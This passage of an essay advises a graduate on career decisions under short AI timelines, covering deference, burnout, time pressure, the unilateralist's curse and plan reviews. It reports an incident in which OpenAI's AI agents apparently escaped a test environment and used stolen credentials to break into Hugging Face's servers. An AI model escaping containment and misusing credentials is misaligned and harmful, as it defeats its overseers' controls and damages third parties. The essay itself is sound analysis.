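She could agree some of this openly with the lead researcher. For example, she might promise to carry out the chosen experiments for six months without reopening the debate over which to run. In return, the researcher would explain the reasons for each project and go through the results with her at the end, including any that count against the plan. She might decide to leave if the researcher repeatedly refused to explain, or asked her to hide an unfavourable result. Six months is a quarter of a two-year deadline, so someone who expects AI very soon should probably review the arrangement every two or three months.

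In the meantime, she should tell people when she is passing on the researcher's opinion. She might say that her supervisor expects automated AI research by 2028 and that she hasn't checked the argument. Otherwise her listeners may count the same judgement twice, which is how a cascade starts.

### When an employer and an employee disagree

An employee's judgement about safety can also conflict with the employer's rules. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026, and they and the company disagree about why.

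The background was a security incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. Korbak and Balesni worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

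*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the reason each of them was given or suspected. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it was because of the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never did. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

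On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had followed the company's working norms at the time. If behaviour that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, they argued, their former colleagues would be "left guessing where the line is". They worried that staff would become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They also denied leaking to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor.

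OpenAI gives a different account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its public statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denies having abandoned its safety commitments.

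OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth. A company that holds dangerous technology needs rules about sensitive information, and sincere concern for safety doesn't entitle anyone to break them. But OpenAI could have been right about the rules and still have frightened other employees, especially if those employees don't know what the three did wrong.

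Nobody disputes that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR. By his account, the dispute was about how he did it. The case is most useful to the graduate as an example of how an employee can agree with an employer's stated goals, take on a task that serves them, and still find that the two sides had different ideas of what the task allowed. Before she accepts a job that involves outside researchers, she should ask for written rules on what she may share, who approves exceptions and where she can take a safety concern. She should also get any unclear instructions clarified in writing. That wouldn't guarantee her job, but it would leave less room for dispute about what she was allowed to do.

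### Keeping the means to leave

Deciding in advance when to stop following someone is only useful if a researcher is able to stop. She needs savings, since a job search in this field can take many months. She also needs people outside the team to know her work, which is easier if she can publish some of it. If the lead researcher is the only person who can recommend her, she will find it hard to disagree with them.

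Changing jobs can be worthwhile even when time is short. With a two-year median deadline, a four-month gap between jobs is worthwhile if the new work is at least 12% more valuable than the old, and an eight-month gap if it is at least 26% more valuable. For someone who comes to think that their project is useless, a close deadline is a reason to leave sooner.

The graduate will only notice that a project is useless if she keeps thinking about it. Nanda suggests spending perhaps 10% of your time in the long run on strategy and forming your own views, and more at the start of your career. He recommends setting a timer for an hour, writing out the case for your work from the beginning, and then attacking every part that seems doubtful. He also suggests explaining a colleague's view back to them until they agree you have understood it. She could do that with her lead researcher in the first week,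 and would probably learn which parts of the plan the researcher is taking on trust from someone else.

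## Avoiding the mistakes that time pressure causes

People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years often treat those years as an emergency, and some have given up sleep, hobbies, degrees or plans for children. A few of these sacrifices may have been worth making, but people in a hurry are often bad at judging which ones.

Anna Salamon, who had worked on AI safety since the late 2000s, argued in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) that how much you should sacrifice in an emergency depends on how long it will last and how well you know what would help.

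How much time you have matters because many ways of getting more done today, such as skipping meals, sleep and exercise, running up debts or calling in favours, leave you less able to work later. Skipping a night's sleep may make sense if you have five hours to finish something, but if you have a year, you will probably get more done by sleeping.

It matters whether people know what would help, because a sacrifice is only worthwhile if it achieves something. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can sensibly work long hours at an exhausting job. Salamon thought AI safety was different, because nobody had an accurate picture of how to make AI safe. She suspected that many people who were wearing themselves out could have contributed at least as much, even within five years, by building general capability. This included engineering skill, scientific knowledge, friendships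 and practice at finishing projects with other people.

Suppose that working as hard as you can on one approach does four units of good if that approach turns out to matter, and none if it doesn't. The same effort put into general capability does one unit whichever approach matters. Specialising is then better only if you have more than a 25% chance of picking the right approach. This comparison doesn't depend on how long the emergency lasts, so the case for general capability can hold on short timelines too. A short timeline undermines it only if it leaves too little time to use that capability.

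Her argument applies less evenly now than in 2022. Researchers know fairly well how to reduce some measurable failures, such as deception in small models, and can check their progress within hours. They know much less about what will keep far more capable AI safe. A sprint makes the most sense for the measurable problems, but AI agents already do well on those.

### Is burnout ever worth it?

Buck Shlegeris, of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied under Salamon's post that a high rate of burnout might be right, though he was very unsure. He thought some people were good enough to hire if they worked obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not for 35. Such a person might do the most good by trying 60 hours and giving up permanently if they couldn't sustain it, especially if later work is worth less because many more people will have joined the field.

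The constant-yearly-chance model used for training can test this. Suppose output rises in proportion to hours, the median deadline is M years away, and someone works 60 hours a week until they burn out after T years and never return. They do more than someone who works 35 hours a week indefinitely only if

1 − 2^(−T/M) > 35/60,

which means that T must be at least 1.26 × M. They would have to last two and a half years with a two-year median, or five years with a four-year median. If work also loses 20% of its value for each year it comes later, the five years falls to 2.2. So Shlegeris's argument gets stronger as timelines shorten, and someone whom nobody would hire at 35 hours has less to lose by trying. But the calculation is generous to long hours, since people rarely have good ideas in proportion to the time they spend at a desk.

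Salamon answered that she would agree if a single engineering project decided everything and the person would matter for only a year or two, but she didn't think either was true. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, perhaps ten, because she would be a negligible part of the field after that. In 2022 she thought she still wasn't negligible. She also thought the work needed people who notice when a project has stopped making sense, and that people are better at noticing this when they work 35 hours a week than when they work 60.

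Other commenters objected to Salamon's defence of leisure. One asked how an hour spent studying Egyptology or repairing motorcycles could do more good than another hour thinking about AI risk. Ben Pace pointed out that people spend much of their free time making themselves happy for the moment and impressing their friends, which doesn't build much general capability. Both objections seem right. An evening off may still be worthwhile because it prevents exhaustion, but that isn't Salamon's argument.

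Rob Bensinger worried that many people need the opposite advice because they ask too little of themselves. He also disliked treating AI and ordinary life as separate subjects, since parents who want their children to grow up have a reason to care about both. Salamon replied that around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait, because she expected AI soon and thought she could help. Most of the people she consulted thought the decision was sound. She later fell into what she called "a sort of bleached out depression", going through the motions of her work. Bensinger said this moved him towards her view about having children, though one person's experience can't show how common the problem is.

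Salamon suggests checking whether someone's response to the emergency is making them more or less capable in general. A person who exercises, studies hard and has dropped pointless obligations may have had a useful wake-up call. A person who lives on stimulants, has no time for textbooks and can't take an interest in anything new is probably burning out. A week's holiday often cures ordinary tiredness but does little for burnout, which can come from doubts about whether the work matters or whether anyone values it. The burnt-out people Pace had in mind had faced heavy expectations with little power, management or support, and someone in that position may need a different manager more than shorter hours.

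### Experiments on time pressure

Hurrying can also make the decision itself worse. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* describes an experiment with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. One group had a 20-minute limit, which was long enough for almost everyone to finish without rushing. They still rushed, finishing with half their time left on average, and got fewer answers right than people with no limit. Even under a much stricter limit, the average participant left a fifth of the time unused.

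Pressure to decide quickly doesn't always cause mistakes. The review *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* cites an experiment in which time limits made people's decisions worse, but paying them to be quick made them faster with no loss of quality. In another study, about a third of participants coped with time pressure by using simpler rules and earned just as much. The review also describes an experiment in which people spent longest on choices between options they valued almost equally, which are the choices where a mistake matters least. If the graduate still can't choose between her two offers after a few weeks, the difference may be too small to justify another month.

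The effects in other experiments vary. *Ubiquitous Working* found that time pressure made arithmetic slightly less accurate, but found no other harm to decision-making or concentration. *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* calls the earlier results "somewhat mixed". The background to *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* reports that people tend to cope with time pressure by searching less, considering fewer features of each option and giving more weight to the bad ones.

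Chess provides evidence from outside the laboratory, and it suits this research because the same player makes many similar decisions under different amounts of pressure (*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, 2022). *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared players' moves with those of a strong chess program and found that players departed from the program's choice more often when they had less time left. They also did so more often on moves they had thought about for longer, probably because hard positions take more thought. So the time someone spends on a decision is a poor guide to its quality.

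These tasks all last minutes or hours, and most have an answer that an experimenter can check. Participants generally can't sleep on the problem or call a friend. No study has randomly assigned people to believe that AGI is three years away and compared their careers a decade later. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people make worse three-year plans than ten-year plans. They are more relevant when somebody reads an alarming forecast and decides that same evening to change their life.

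Even a deadline three years away leaves time to wait a week before deciding, which helps people avoid a rushed choice. With a two-year median deadline, they would lose about 0.7% of their expected future work by waiting, even if they did nothing else that week.

### Leaving a degree

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later left. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She now works at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and doesn't plan to return. *College life with short AGI timelines* estimates that over three years, around ten Boston students dropped out or took leave because of AGI.

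Its author's standard reply to friends who asked whether they should leave was "Drop out to do what?" Blair has an answer, at least now, but others have found the question harder. *Arguments for and against me dropping out* lists short timelines among the biggest reasons to go, but gives no clear plan for afterwards beyond working as some kind of generalist. In *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a 19-year-old mathematics student who had read *AI 2027* expected AGI to do his intellectual work better and more cheaply by the time he graduated in 2027, so he planned to get some manual qualification quickly instead.

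He may turn out to be right about AI, but even if a degree will lose its value, he still needs a good plan for what to do instead. It's a warning sign when someone can explain at length why they should leave university but can't describe what they would do the following Monday. Taking a leave of absence is safer than withdrawing, because a student on leave can usually come back if the plan fails.

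### Changing projects after every forecast

The leader of one campaign to pause AI development has watched people drop projects that might have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster. The alternatives they found were usually worse, which is why they hadn't been pursuing them already. Many projects do some good each month, but these people seemed to think that a project counts only if it finishes before the median forecast date.

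Forecasts can move by more than a year in a single quarter. If you take three months to become useful on a new project and switch after every quarterly update, you will leave each project before you contribute much to it.

You can recognise this mistake by asking whether the new forecast changes which option is best or only how worried you feel. When the job also taught the graduate something, she needed almost the same gain from training under the early forecast as under the late one, so a six-month shift in the forecast is unlikely to reverse her choice.

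### Skipping review

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that researchers with short timelines often see academic publishing as a waste of time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

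But researchers who skip outside review miss errors that their friends share. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. According to the paper, a small, overlapping group of people who already expect dangerous AI wrote most of the scheming papers, so they may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Specialists in language processing also complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. In their hurry, those newcomers skipped older literature that would have saved them time.

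Researchers can get much of the benefit of outside review without waiting three months. They can post a paper online immediately and submit it for review afterwards, or send a draft to two critics outside their circle and give them a week. David Krueger, an AI professor, once collected safety researchers' reasons for not publishing in the usual places. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, but a team that gives this reason probably needs outside review more than most.

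### Naming a year

A forecaster who publishes only median dates will look wrong half the time, even if perfectly calibrated, because half of those dates will pass without the event. In his essay for Forethought, Ord adds that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the prediction failed, which is less than four weeks away for people who took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

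Jack Clark of Anthropic has worried about a similar problem in policy work. Dramatic demonstrations of how people could misuse AI may get officials to act, but if the harm doesn't follow, officials may ignore the next warning.

People have also damaged their own lives by planning around a date. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that RAND Corporation staff who worked on nuclear strategy didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money. He thinks this may not have been so crazy, given the risks they knew about. He is more critical of religious groups that set a date for Judgment Day, because they often made poor decisions even given their own beliefs.

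Keeping quiet until everyone is sure would be a mistake too, particularly as most of the recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow. The graduate could state both ends of her forecast. If she gives the early and late forecasts equal weight, she could say that the milestone has about a one-in-three chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a slightly higher chance of taking more than ten years. No single outcome could prove this wrong, as critics may complain, so they would have to score many of her forecasts together. Someone who can't say what they would tell their audience if their predicted date passed without the milestone is relying too much on that date.

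### Acting without asking

Suppose that five researchers each know a way round the safeguards on a widely used AI model, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is a good idea. Any one of them can publish alone. The chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that this happens even if everyone is unselfish and no more likely to overestimate an act's value than to underestimate it, because the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. The chance rises to 65% with ten researchers and 88% with 20. Short timelines make the problem worse if they lead people to think there isn't time to ask.

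Consulting others helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent, but much less if they all rely on the same source, as newcomers who defer to one expert do. In every column of the table, each person has a 10% chance of being wrong. In the middle column, half of that risk comes from a report that misleads all five people at once.

| Rule for publishing | Independent mistakes | Half the risk shared | All of it shared |
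|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| Two must agree | 8% | 7% | 10% |
| A majority must agree | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Requiring everyone's consent would overcorrect. If publishing were good and each of five people independently had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, requiring unanimity would block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, since one person's mistake can block a good action.

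People who can't consult anyone can still require stronger evidence before acting. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the act looks better than doing nothing. If four people could each act, they should do so only if it looks better by at least one standard deviation of their error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who know they are fallible will already be more careful. A group can also let its members keep arguing against a decision while they comply with it, a principle Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought".

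One objection is that many people have done good by ignoring the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that loyalty, punishment and habit already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm overall. They suggest that the curse may have partly offset excessive conformity, and that scientists are now less prone to such conformity.

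One commenter on the critique pointed out that the model assumes everyone cares about the common good. That assumption may not have held for Ellsberg's colleagues, who were involved in the policy that the Pentagon Papers exposed. If an employee wants to report a danger at an AI company, a vote among people whose pay depends on the company isn't a neutral test, and it would be better to ask a lawyer or a trusted outsider. A researcher who wants to publish a method of attack has far less excuse for not asking others, because most of the people she could ask want the same outcome.

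### When to wait

Delay has risks too. In his Forethought essay, Ord warns against waiting for forecasters to settle when AI will arrive, because they probably won't until there is time only for hasty measures. He writes that officials who pick whichever timeline they prefer are like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Waiting is worthwhile when it would reveal something and the step is hard to undo. Let q be the chance that the step is a mistake, R the cost of undoing it, and D the cost of the delay if the step is right. If waiting would reveal the mistake, you should wait when

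q × R > (1 − q) × D.

If waiting would reveal only half of such mistakes, the left side is half as large. If it would reveal none, the left side is zero and acting now is the better choice.

Suppose a student wants to leave university for a job that has a 30% chance of falling through, and a written offer will take a month. If withdrawing and then having to start again would set the student back a year, the expected loss from leaving now is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months. The expected loss from waiting is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 months, so the student should wait for the offer. If a leave of absence would let the student return with a loss of only two months, the expected loss from leaving now falls to 0.6 months, and it makes sense to go now. The forecast and the chance of getting the job are the same in both cases.

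For steps that could harm many people and can't be undone, even a small doubt justifies a pause. If a mistaken publication would do a hundred times as much harm as a month's delay, a 1% chance of being mistaken is enough to justify waiting. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks together. The pause was short because they had a specific question to answer, and they agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975, less than a year later.

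The graduate's engineering job is fairly easy to leave, so she shouldn't delay starting it to wait for the next forecast. Turning down the training place may be harder to reverse. She could ask the programme to hold her place for a year and, if it agrees, start the job straight away. If it refuses, she has a reason to spend a week or two talking to former trainees and engineers before she decides.

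### A plan from 2023

In 2023, Shlegeris decided to work with more measured urgency. He had spent much of the previous year feeling exhausted and rushed, and guessed that this had made him less productive. He chose to plan as if he had four years before AI progress required a major change in his work, then three more before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. Four years was shorter than his median estimate for the first period, so the plan already allowed for faster progress than he expected.

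He compared the coming year to the first year of a four-year American degree. Each month is about 2% of the four years, which is enough to matter but leaves room to learn. He planned to put about 70% of his effort into his current research and about 20% into learning things with no immediate use. He would also make some small preparations for the later period, such as asking people at AI companies whether his ideas for working with them made sense.

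Counted from 2023, the four years end in 2027 and the other three in 2030. He defined the later period as the time when AI companies believe they are building models that will soon transform the world. Anthropic's recent statements suggest that this period has begun or is about to, so four years was a good planning figure, though perhaps slightly long. If he had planned around his median, he would have been later still. If he had sprinted as though he had two years, he would have had to keep going through 2026, when the research mattered more than before.

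Some of the developments he gave as reasons for changing course have also happened. He spent much of his time building artificial examples of dangerous AI behaviour, and expected this to become less useful once real models did obviously alarming things. This year OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. He also thought it might become valuable to know how to lead a research group of AIs, and teams of AI agents now do some kinds of safety research.

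One plan that has held up doesn't prove his method is reliable, since he could have been lucky with the number. A researcher who copied only the four years and waited until 2027 to reconsider might now be late. The number was less useful than his notes on which parts of his work would stop making sense and what would have to change before they did.

### Review dates and triggers

The graduate can do the same before she starts. As a rough rule, she could review her plan every one-eighth of her median timeline, which is every three months for a two-year median, every six months for a four-year median and every 18 months for a 12-year median. The chance of the deadline arriving between two reviews is then about 8%. If each review takes two days, quarterly reviews use about 3% of her working time.

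Some events shouldn't wait for the next review. She could agree on a list with a friend who will ask her about it.

| What happens | What she does |
|---|---|
| For a month, AI agents build experiments as well as she does | Asks to move to choosing and checking experiments, or looks for another job |
| An AI company hands most of its research to AI, and outsiders confirm it | Stops work that companies couldn't adopt within a few months |
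| Governments begin a slowdown that inspectors can verify | Reconsiders longer training |
| A week off doesn't restore her interest in the work | Cuts her hours or changes her working conditions |
| A company releases a new model, or one forecaster changes a median | Nothing until the next review |

Suppose she starts in January 2027 and her deadline hasn't arrived by her fourth quarterly review, at the end of the year. The early forecast gave that a 50% chance and the late one 97%, so if she began by trusting them equally, she should then give the early one a weight of 50/(50 + 97), or 34%. Her chance of having at least two more years would be about 85%, compared with 67% today. Two years of training would be less risky then than it is now, and after a year on the job she would have a much better idea of what she needed to learn.
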